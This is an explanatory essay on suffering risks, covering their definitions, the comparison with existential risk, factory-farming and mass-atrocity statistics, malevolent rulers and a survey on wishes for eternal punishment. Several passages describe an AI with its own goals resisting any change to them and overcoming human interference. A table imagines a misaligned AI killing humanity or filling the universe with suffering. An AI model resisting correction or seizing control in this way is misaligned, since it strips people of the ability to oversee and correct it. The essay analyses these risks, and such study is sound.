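# Suffering risks: futures worse than human extinction

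## What counts as a suffering risk

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. Max Daniel (2017) illustrates this kind of event in *S-risks* with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a copy of a human mind that runs inside a small egg-shaped device, refuses to work as the butler of a smart home. Matt, whose job is to make such copies comply, speeds up her experience of time so that she lives through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

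Daniel points out that Greta's confinement is not an s-risk, because it happens to only one mind. The same treatment of an enormous population of such minds would be an s-risk. The story also rests on two assumptions common in discussions of s-risks. The first is that there can be digital minds, meaning minds that run on a computer, whether they are AI systems, simulated creatures or copies of brains. The second is that digital minds can be sentient, meaning that they can have experiences, including suffering. According to Daniel, most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for sentient digital minds in principle, though philosophers still dispute the question. If no computer can feel anything, many of the best-known scenarios would not count as s-risks, but those about humans and animals still would.

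### An absolute and a relative definition

Daniel defines an s-risk in absolute terms, as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets a slightly different threshold of suffering several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the current level.

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines an s-risk as a risk of "cosmically significant" suffering. The essay was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on this problem. Althaus and Gloor judge significance relative to expected future suffering, counting only the part that someone's actions could affect.

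The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history comes to 1 unit, a well-informed forecaster expects a billion units in the future, and some event would add 1,000 units. The event is an s-risk on the absolute definition, because it would add a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has seen so far, but not on the relative definition, because it would add only a millionth to the expected total.

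The relative version avoids calling a future an s-risk just because its population is huge. A happy civilisation spread over a galaxy would contain so many people that even a rare and painful disease could add up to more suffering than Earth has ever seen. Labelling that whole future an s-risk would suggest that somebody ought to prevent it, which hardly anyone believes. However, the relative version also lets a risk gain or lose the label for unrelated reasons. If new evidence shows that some other disaster is far more likely than people thought, expected future suffering goes up, and the 1,000-unit event looks smaller beside it. The comparison also has to be between the future with the event and the future without it. A forecast already includes the suffering from an event that is almost certain to happen, so measuring against the forecast would exclude the most certain catastrophes.

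The choice of definition matters little for most scenarios researchers discuss, because they imagine scenarios large enough to meet both definitions. The absolute definition is easier to apply.

### Where the large numbers come from

How much suffering the future could contain depends first on how many minds could exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made rough estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there would be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years. Settling other star systems would raise the total to at least 10^34 years of biological human life, and running minds on computers would raise it to at least 10^54 years.

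Bostrom derives the last number from an estimate that one star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and an assumption that a human brain performs about 10^17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^25 emulated human minds running at the same time around a single star.

Bostrom worked out these figures to show how much humanity would lose by dying out. They also show that a future can be very good on average and still contain more misery than all of history. The biological estimate is 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives. If only one in a billion of those lives were wretched, there would be 10^23 wretched lives, ten million times the number of people who could ever live on Earth under Bostrom's assumptions.

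Duration matters as well as numbers. Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni gives AI as a likely cause. An AI system with its own goals judges any plan to change them by those same goals, so it will usually act to keep them. If such a system overcame its rivals and human interference, its goals could shape events for a very long time.

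AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding s-risks. An aligned system does what its users want, and they may be cruel or not care about digital minds. And people might be able to steer even a misaligned system away from the worst behaviour.

### S-risks and existential risks

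An existential risk, as Bostrom defines it, is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential. Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk. The others are permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches mature technology; flawed realisation, where it reaches it in a way that wastes nearly all the value it could have achieved; and subsequent ruination, where a good start later goes irreversibly wrong.

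People often use "existential risk" to mean extinction risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against equating the two, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, at the latest when the universe runs down. An extinction that comes after humanity has done most of what it could do is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

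A future can involve human extinction, vast suffering, both or neither. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives an example of each combination, all involving a misaligned AI with general abilities at or above the human level.

| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
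| **Vast suffering** | The AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| **No vast suffering** | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as pets, which limits their growth without making them miserable |

All four cells contain existential risks, and the s-risks are in the top row. So ignoranceprior and colleagues conclude that s-risks are a kind of existential risk, since they too would curtail humanity's potential.

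Althaus and Gloor disagree, and an example in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay shows why. In it, a future has 10^35 happy individuals, and an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. (Some web copies lose the superscripts and print 1035 and 1025.) The unhappy group is more than a quadrillion times the present human population. But there are ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, and most people would say humanity had come very close to fulfilling its potential. So the event is an s-risk but not an existential risk.

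How far one accepts this depends on one's exchange rate, which is the amount of happiness one thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If k is the number of happy lives needed to outweigh one unhappy life, the value of the future, counted in happy lives, is 10^35 − k × 10^25. If k is 1, the event reduces the total by one ten-billionth. If k is a billion, it reduces the total by a tenth, which is a serious loss but leaves a very good future. The total is zero when k is ten billion, and negative when k is higher. So almost anyone who thinks that happiness can outweigh suffering at all can accept the example, but those who think that no amount of happiness could make up for such lives cannot.

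The disagreement is harder to avoid when the numbers are less lopsided. Daniel, who presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risk and then qualifies this, imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, anyone who gives suffering more than three times the weight of happiness would prefer an empty universe. Whether such a future destroys humanity's potential or fulfils it is a moral question that a sharper definition won't settle. Bostrom accepts something like this when he says that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept.

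Bostrom's framework can include outcomes worse than extinction. He sorts risks by scope (how many are affected, up to all future generations) and severity (how badly), with "crushing" as the most severe level. In a note, he says the severity scale could extend to "hellish", for conditions much worse than death, but he does not explore the possibility. Daniel takes up this idea and places s-risks at the far end of both scales.

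In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the related term "hyperexistential risk" for a "fate worse than death", specifically an AI whose effects are worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. (Paperclips are a stock example of a worthless goal that an AI might pursue.) Hyperexistential risks are compared with extinction, whereas s-risks are defined by an amount of suffering, so a future can meet one definition without meeting the other. If an AI kept a few million people alive in torment for a century, that would be worse than a quick death for everyone, but it would not exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. According to ignoranceprior and colleagues, all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. That seems wrong if the future with 10^35 happy individuals counts as an s-risk, because most people would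 much prefer it to extinction.

One complaint about the name "suffering risk" is that it doesn't convey how much is at stake, as "existential" does. In ordinary English, it could describe a bad flu season. It also leaves no good term for a risk of suffering that is large but not astronomical. "Catastrophic suffering risk" could fill that gap, but it sounds worse than "suffering risk" even though it is meant to describe something milder. "Risk of astronomical suffering" avoids the problem but is clumsier.

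### Moral views that give s-risks weight

Much of the interest in s-risks comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In the moderate versions DiGiovanni describes, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. These versions have a high exchange rate, in the terms above. Negative utilitarianism, as DiGiovanni presents it, gives intense suffering absolute priority, so no amount of other goods can justify a net increase in it. A third position is that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone can hold this position without thinking that relieving suffering matters more than making existing people happier.

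One can care about s-risks without holding any of these views. A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally still has reason to prevent an enormous amount of suffering, and as Daniel notes, suffering is undesirable under every plausible value system, other things being equal. Moral views differ on how much priority to give prevention when it competes with other aims.

How much priority an s-risk deserves depends not only on its severity but also on how likely it is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already working on it. A terrible outcome with a probability of zero would deserve no effort. Daniel rejects the argument that everyone should work on s-risks first because they are the worst risks and the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.

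### Kinds of s-risk

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of the most efficient way to reach a goal. Whoever pursues the goal either does not care about the suffering or would prefer a painless method but will not give up efficiency for it. Baumann's examples include production that relies on learning systems able to feel pain, scientific simulations of conscious creatures, and violent entertainment whose characters turn out to be sentient.

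An agential s-risk involves intent to cause harm. Sadism is the simplest motive. Baumann also lists hatred between groups, retributivism (the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering does no good) and threats during a war to bring about the worst outcome the other side can imagine.

Natural s-risks do not require a powerful agent. Wild animals starve, fall ill and get eaten, and if the same happens on many planets, the total suffering could be astronomical.

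The type of s-risk depends on who causes the suffering and why. If life full of suffering arises by itself on distant planets, the s-risk is natural, but if humans bring wildlife there while making those planets habitable, Baumann classes it as incidental. Greta's case is harder to classify. Like a factory owner who harms animals for profit, Matt takes no pleasure in the suffering he causes. But the factory owner would lose nothing if the animals felt no pain, whereas Matt's method works only because Greta suffers. DiGiovanni counts any s-risk that an intelligent being causes intentionally as agential, even when the suffering is only a means, so a mass version of Greta's treatment would be agential.

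Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three, since nothing observed so far suggests that animal life is common in the universe. DiGiovanni is less sure, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the absence of visible alien civilisations is only weak evidence against creatures that can suffer but build nothing a telescope could detect.

Baumann adds some distinctions that apply across these classes. The victims may be humans, other animals or artificial minds, and he pays most attention to the last two because he expects others to neglect them. Some s-risks are beyond anyone's influence, such as suffering in regions of space that the expansion of the universe has put out of reach, and he sees no point in working on those. Others are still unknown. Medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and Baumann thinks that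 all the scenarios he can name might be only a small fraction of the total. He therefore sketches many of them briefly, so that readers don't take a single vivid example to represent all s-risks.

Baumann models incidental s-risks on factory farming. It causes immense suffering because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, though hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. He excludes it from s-risks only because the scale of the suffering is too small.

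## Factory farming and mass atrocities as evidence about the future

Nobody has observed an s-risk occur, so people have to judge the likelihood of one from smaller cases. Factory farming, Baumann's model for incidental s-risks, shows how much suffering people will cause without wanting it, and the mass killings of the past two centuries show what people have done to one another on purpose.

### Animals on farms

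Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a compilation of United Nations data. Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* puts the number of chickens alone at more than 200 million a day. Fish farms killed an estimated 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion, according to Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*. Together, these come to almost 220 billion animals a year, nearly twice the 117 billion humans who have ever lived, by an estimate cited in Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*. Fishing fleets catch another 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year and generally kill them without stunning, according to a study that Compassion in World Farming (2024), a campaign group, helped to write.

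Deaths per year are a poor measure of suffering because some animals live much longer than others. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, estimates that farms hold 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish at any one time. If 31 billion land animals are alive at a time and 88 billion die each year, the average one lives for about four months.

The institute estimates that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms, which crowd or confine animals to produce as much as possible at low cost. It warns that the land figure relies heavily on older numbers whose method is unclear. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* also gives about three quarters for land animals, based on the American share and the assumption that other countries farm less intensively, so the figure is an informed guess. How much suffering factory farming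 causes depends on what chickens and fish can feel, and most factory-farmed animals are fish.

Farm workers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. They also typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth.

Egg production shows how such practices spread without anyone wanting the suffering. Cages let a farmer keep more hens in a building with less labour, so the eggs cost less. Other farmers have to match the price or lose customers, and shoppers who compare prices don't see how the hens are kept. Hatcheries in the EU also kill around 330 million male chicks a year, because males of the laying breeds produce no eggs and too little meat to pay for their feed.

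Both practices save very little money. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports a European Commission estimate that ending them would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. About 0.1 cents of that is for the chicks, mainly for technology that identifies an embryo's sex before it hatches. The other 0.2 cents or so is for moving hens out of cages, which comes to about 60 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. The estimates are provisional, and some farmers would pay more. Even so, the estimates are evidence against the hope that unwanted suffering will disappear as soon as a cheap alternative exists.

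Rising human welfare has not reduced the number of animals killed for food either. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, while the number of land animals killed for meat has risen continuously for the past 60 years, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, according to Sentient Media. Chickens are small, so a kilogram of chicken takes far more animals than a kilogram of beef. The number of farmed fish killed each year rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Growth shows some signs of slowing. Faunalytics finds that the percentage increases for land animals are getting smaller and that the wild fish catch is flat. But the number of land animals killed grew by 1.85% in 2024, more than twice as fast as the human population.

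Reform has been slow even where it has strong public support. About 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition to end caged farming, and the Commission promised to propose a ban covering all farmed species by 2023. It missed that date (Compassion in World Farming, *It’s time to end cages*). In November 2026 the campaigners won a court case that obliges the Commission to set a timetable, according to Euronews' *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?* (2026). A leaked draft law would give existing egg producers 12 years to convert, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. The Commission is expected to present its proposal on 9 December 2026.

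About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's laying flock, were still in cages in 2025, so nearly two thirds were already living outside them. That is a real change in how farmers treat hens, but it does nothing about the number of animals. Slaughterhouses worldwide killed 1.6 billion more land animals in 2024 than in 2023, almost twelve times the number of hens that the EU law would free. (The comparison flatters the growth somewhat, because most of the extra animals were birds with very short lives.)

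### Mass killings since 1800

On deliberate harm, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million people, and the ten worst killed 181 million of them, or 68%.

The essay is mainly about fanaticism, which it defines as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. It argues that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst events, including the atrocities of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that began with a self-proclaimed messiah. The exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which the essay attributes mainly to rivalry between great powers.

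They also sorted the deaths by regime type and by motive, using only events with more than 500,000 deaths. These events account for 253 million deaths, or 95% of the total. The last row of each breakdown below is the remainder after subtracting the figures they give.

| Breakdown | Group | Deaths (millions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **By regime** | Totalitarian | 153 | 60% |
| | Authoritarian | 76 | 30% |
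| | Democracies and non-state groups | 24 | 10% |
| **By motive** | Fanatical | 174 | 69% |
| | Not fanatical | 40 | 16% |
| | Neither label | 39 | 15% |

Democracies account for less than 3%. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control private life and belief as well as politics, caused 138 million of the 174 million fanatical deaths. Because fanaticism and totalitarianism overlap so much, the totals can't show whether ideology or the system of government causes more of the deaths. Althaus and colleagues think ideology comes first, because Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views long before they took power.

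All of these numbers are rough. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900 alone. The totals also depend on which deaths are counted. Althaus and colleagues count only intentional killing, because they think it is better evidence of what people want. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which they think Stalin deliberately made worse. They leave out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and those in British India (25 to 30 million). In the Indian case, they blame colonialism and free-market ideology for worsening droughts but see no intention to starve people. However, they include deaths from hunger and disease for three nineteenth-century events because the records are so poor.

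Adding both sets of famines would barely change the totalitarian share, but it would raise the democratic share from under 3% to roughly a tenth if Britain counts as a democracy. Excluding the famines also makes the list less informative about s-risks, because a list of intentional killings can only be evidence about agential s-risks, and mass starvation through indifference or bad theory is closer to incidental s-risks.

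The list's starting date excludes most deaths from slavery. The Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Counting these 30 million deaths as non-fanatical would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 61%, but a list that went further back would also include religious wars and the Mongol conquests.

The Atlantic slave trade is hard to classify as either agential or incidental harm. The traders wanted money, and they lost some with each captive who died at sea. But the plantations depended on deliberate cruelty, because slaveholders used pain and the fear of it to make people work. In *Black Mirror*, Matt likewise breaks Greta to make her work. None of this required hatred, though racism made slavery easier to defend.

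Death tolls also miss the suffering of people who stay alive. Althaus and colleagues give the example of North Korea, where they attribute a few hundred thousand deaths to the regime in recent decades, which would put it below the 500,000-death threshold for their breakdown. But the country has 26 million inhabitants, most of them extremely poor and nearly half malnourished. The state restricts where they can go and what they can learn, and it punishes dissent with forced labour, torture and execution in prison camps. South Koreans, who belonged to the same country until the mid-twentieth century, are more than 20 times richer.

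This gap between deaths and suffering matters because death ends a victim's suffering. A future with an astronomical amount of suffering would need victims who stay alive or a steady supply of new ones, and in that respect it would resemble North Korea or a chicken farm more than a massacre.

### Disputes over the causes

Some critics think the emphasis on fanatics understates the responsibility of liberal states. In Indonesia in 1965–66, an anti-communist purge killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers. The underlying spreadsheet includes some atrocities of this kind, so the complaint is mostly about who gets the blame, because sorting deaths by the regime that did the killing hides the role of the foreign governments that helped.

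One reply is that the anti-communists were fanatics too, and that Western governments betrayed liberal principles by supporting them. That may be true, but many communists similarly say that Stalin betrayed communism. If every liberal atrocity counts as a departure from liberalism, while communist atrocities count as products of communism, the comparison will always favour liberalism. The people who decided which events were fanatical were also arguing that fanaticism matters most. The percentages depend on their judgement, though the case for calling the Nazis or the Taiping rebels fanatical hardly does.

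A commenter on the essay by Althaus and colleagues argues instead that atrocities come from imbalances of power. On this view, the Mongols and the European colonisers killed on a huge scale because they could, and ideology was often incidental. Althaus and colleagues reply that a dominant power can also bring peace, as they think the United States did between about 1990 and 2015, so the dominant power's values are what matter.

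Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, combines the two ideas. In his model, atrocities are attempts to gain territory, and group identity makes them worse. He finds that religion, ethnicity and ideology were all associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, but these associations don't show how many of the killings would have happened anyway. One clear advantage of the power explanation is that it also fits factory farming, where people have almost total power over chickens but don't hate them.

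### Whether the pattern will continue

The best reason to doubt that the future will resemble this record is moral progress. Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history, and European courts once routinely used torture to get confessions. Governments have since outlawed both almost everywhere, though neither has disappeared. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that violence as a whole has declined, an argument summarised in the blog post *Ranking Historic Atrocities*. Althaus and colleagues cite estimates of 277 to 595 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year in early farming societies and 103 to 124 among hunter-gatherers, compared with 75 in the twentieth century, including the world wars. If that trend continues, the people who settle other star systems may be much kinder than people are now.

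But the trend is less certain than these averages suggest. The charity evaluator GiveWell calculates that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone caused about 50 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year, averaged over the twentieth century. It sees no clear improvement in large atrocities, and concludes that the overall risk of a violent death has probably fallen, but perhaps not by much. Inference's *The Best of Times* describes how peaceful Europe was between 1878 and 1914, just before most of the century's 231 million violent deaths. Anyone who extended the recent trend in 1913 would have made a badly wrong forecast.

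This is to be expected when a few events dominate the total. The ten worst atrocities killed an average of about 18 million people each, and the other 106 an average of about 800,000. A few quiet decades are therefore weak evidence about the risk of another very large event. The same problem weakens the pessimistic argument. Three of the ten entries belong to the Second World War, so the claim that fanaticism drove eight of the ten worst events rests on about half a dozen episodes, several of them closely connected. That is too few to support a confident forecast about the next century, let alone about other star systems.

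The number of victims can also grow while the rate of violence falls. If the rate halves and the population grows a hundredfold, there will be fifty times as many victims. S-risks concern the total amount of suffering, so moral progress would have to outpace the growth in the number of minds to reduce it.

The moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, would also have to include the minds at risk of suffering. Enslaved people helped the campaign for abolition by revolting, escaping and publishing accounts of what had happened to them. Animals can do very little of that, and factory farming developed after most countries had abolished slavery. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, whereas factory farming is about a century old and already has organised opponents, which is some reason for optimism. So far, though, those opponents have improved conditions for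 some animals while the total number of farmed animals has kept growing.

Althaus and colleagues expect deliberate harm to matter more in the long run, because an advanced civilisation could get rid of the harms that nobody wants, as people have already begun to do with disease and famine. If they are right, atrocities are a better guide to the future than farms. However, disease and famine hurt humans, who control the technology. For chickens and fish, better technology has meant more animals in closer confinement. Whether unwanted suffering disappears depends on whether those in power care enough to pay for the alternative, and many people have not yet paid an extra fifth of a cent per egg to keep hens out of cages.

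The worst atrocities on the list also ended, usually because an army defeated the perpetrators or their leader died. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the terror eased in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died. A cruel regime that had achieved lock-in would not have these weaknesses. North Korea, whose system has survived the deaths of two leaders, may be a closer precedent for such a regime than any of the ten deadliest events.

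## Sadistic, vengeful and fanatical rulers

How much suffering a permanent dictatorship would cause depends on what the dictator wants. Most tyrants have hurt people to get something else, such as obedience or land, and could stop once they had it. A ruler who enjoys making people suffer, or thinks enemies deserve to, has less reason to stop.

### Dark traits among the powerful

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolent actors by four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others to gain power or wealth and are indifferent to morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists get pleasure from other people's pain. All four traits come in degrees and tend to occur together.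 Many people show mild forms of them, such as flattering a boss or enjoying a political opponent's embarrassment, but a malevolent actor in this sense has a very high level of at least some of the traits.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the main examples of such rulers. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he repeatedly watched the film of their deaths. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Althaus and Baumann also list Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and the first two Kims of North Korea. They admit that judgments about dead people's personalities are uncertain, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would make the link between dark traits and atrocities look stronger than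 it is.

They give two reasons why malevolent people may be overrepresented among the powerful. Such people want power more than others do, and they are better at getting it in violent politics, because anyone reluctant to murder or betray a rival is at a disadvantage. Revolutions and collapsing states should therefore favour them most.

It is also possible that power makes people cruel, in which case removing cruel candidates beforehand would achieve less. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. (Both also inherited a state that had already crushed its opponents, so the comparison doesn't isolate personality.)

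### How common the traits are

*What is malevolence?*, which Althaus wrote with two co-authors in 2024, collects estimates of how common psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder are in the general population. It cites a pooled analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults, that put psychopathy at about 4.5%. The figure was 1.2% on a widely used checklist that gives a lot of weight to crime, and 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder depend even more on the definition. In one American survey of 43,093 adults, the rate was 6.2% if one symptom had to cause problems in a person's life and 1.0% if all the symptoms that counted towards the diagnosis had to.

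More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a 16-item questionnaire on dark traits. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and 21% said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. Many of them were probably just expressing hatred. Candidates for German state parliaments scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale, which fits the idea that politics attracts dark personalities, though students are an odd comparison group.

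Callousness tends to go with impulsiveness. This finding is reassuring because impulsiveness leads to prison more often than to government office. People who are both callous and patient are the greater worry, and nobody knows how many there are. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who have committed crimes or sought treatment, and a clever person could still fake any existing test.

### Death, revolt and helpers

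Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had been able to use mind uploading (copying a brain into a computer) and an obedient AI with human-level general abilities. Unlike every dictator so far, such a ruler would not have to die, and might come to control the whole planet and eventually other star systems.

Revolt would also become harder. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that internal protest has not overthrown any of the most totalitarian regimes, even though those regimes lacked advanced AI. A regime with advanced AI could watch everyone at all times and write propaganda for each citizen.

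A dictator also needs soldiers, guards and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or warn a victim. If AI systems did those jobs and always obeyed, the dictator could do things that no human staff would agree to. A person might not need to control a state first, because a sufficiently powerful AI could provide the force that used to require an army.

### Where the wish for suffering comes from

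*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism more broadly than most psychologists do, as any intrinsic preference for more suffering. This includes a preference that depends on believing the victim deserves it, and the sadist does not have to feel any enjoyment. The definition excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic, such as that of bullfight spectators who may admire the skill and feel no empathy for the bull, but do not want it to suffer.

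Buhler suggests that evolution favoured vengeful people because others were afraid to exploit them. Someone who wanted offenders to suffer would punish them reliably, without calculating the benefits. There is some evidence that people don't punish mainly to deter. They base a punishment more on the offence than on how the punishment is likely to affect future behaviour, and in economic games they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Cruelty may also have helped people to terrify enemies and dominate rivals in their own group. None of this easily explains why some people kidnap strangers and torture them in secret. Buhler tentatively attributes such behaviour to old motives misfiring in new conditions.

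Explanations like these are hard to test. But if Buhler is right about revenge, the wish to see wrongdoers suffer is a normal part of human psychology, and a regime could appeal to it in people who would never hurt a stranger for fun.

### Fanaticism and endless punishment

Althaus and colleagues think that fanaticism is most dangerous when it combines certainty, hatred of an enemy seen as evil, and willingness to use any means. A Nazi who weighed evidence might change his mind, and someone who hated a group but rejected violence would do much less damage. Strong conviction alone does not make someone this dangerous. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence and opposed violence.

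Malevolent people are usually self-centred, whereas many fanatics are willing to die for their cause. The two groups overlap, because people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann already thought that extremist ideologies had plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people were already working against those ideologies or for political stability.

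Fanaticism matters for s-risks mainly because it may remove the usual limits on people's wish for retribution. Most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Fanatics may count everyone who disagrees with them as evil, and if they think evil people can never be redeemed, they have no reason to end the punishment.

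A belief in deserved punishment could be worse than ordinary sadism. A sadist who wants to watch suffering can only watch a limited amount, and *What is malevolence?* leaves open whether powerful sadists would bother to create suffering that they could never observe. Someone who believes in deserved punishment wants it to happen whether or not anyone is watching, and wants more of it when there are more enemies. Sadists may also dislike their own urges. In one study, even people with relatively high levels of dark traits rated those traits as more unlikeable than likeable. A fanatic and his followers, by contrast, believe that the punishment is morally right.

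Althaus and colleagues worry most about religious versions of this idea, though they know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. Christianity and Islam both reserve that judgement for God, so most believers would consider building one blasphemous, and many reject eternal torment altogether. The danger would come from someone who misread scripture as a set of instructions. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. Secular hatred could also motivate someone to build a hell. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky has described a fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he insists he would never want to carry it out.

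### The survey on eternal punishment

To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their quality criteria. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell did not exist, people "should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
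- The participant would, if able, "create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever".
- The world should have a system of that kind.

Participants also chose how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should experience unbearable pain, with options from "Not at all" through minutes and hours to "Millions of years" and "Forever". In a separate question, they used a slider from 0% to 100% to indicate what proportion of all the people in the world they thought deserve unbearable pain forever.

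The headline figures include only people who agreed with the statement (at least 5 out of 7), chose "Forever" and put the deserving proportion at 1% or more. The table gives the range across the countries in each group.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
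| "I would create such a system" | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Far fewer people passed the combined test than agreed with the hell statement alone. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Agreement with the hell statement alone was 18–20% in the American and British samples and 51–57% in the other four countries. Some people may have wanted hell as a deterrent, and others were probably answering carelessly. On the slider question alone, more than half of all participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more.

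Althaus and colleagues excluded almost two thirds of the people they surveyed. Those who remained had passed two attention checks, said that they had answered honestly and given a plausible age. An earlier question asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and the researchers also dropped anyone whose "happy" and "unbearable pain" percentages totalled more than 110%. They repeated the analysis on a stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey language, wrote thoughtful comments and gave percentages that never totalled more than 100%. This group was somewhat less retributive, but the results were similar, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the finding.

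The differences between countries are less reliable. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants met the criteria, and even their answers were inconsistent. The British and most of the American participants seem to have come from one online panel and those in the other four countries from another, so some of the differences may be between panels rather than countries. Among the Americans, 39% of those on the first panel were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% on the second, which is much closer to the national figure. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words such as "evil" may still mean different things in different languages.

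People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism (a rank correlation of 0.25) and on several items meant to measure fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, and many people who wanted to create hell were not especially sadistic, as one would expect if they were thinking about justice.

### Would anyone act on it?

Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for participants, and Althaus and colleagues note that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are notoriously unreliable. A hurried participant may read a question about eternal punishment as a question about whether evil people are bad. The slider is also poorly suited to small groups. Someone who had a few thousand tyrants in mind should have chosen a number very close to zero, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. If 80 million people suffered continuously, their combined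 years of suffering would exceed all the years humans have ever lived after roughly 44,000 years, assuming 117 billion past lives averaging 30 years. Few participants are likely to have thought about anything on that scale.

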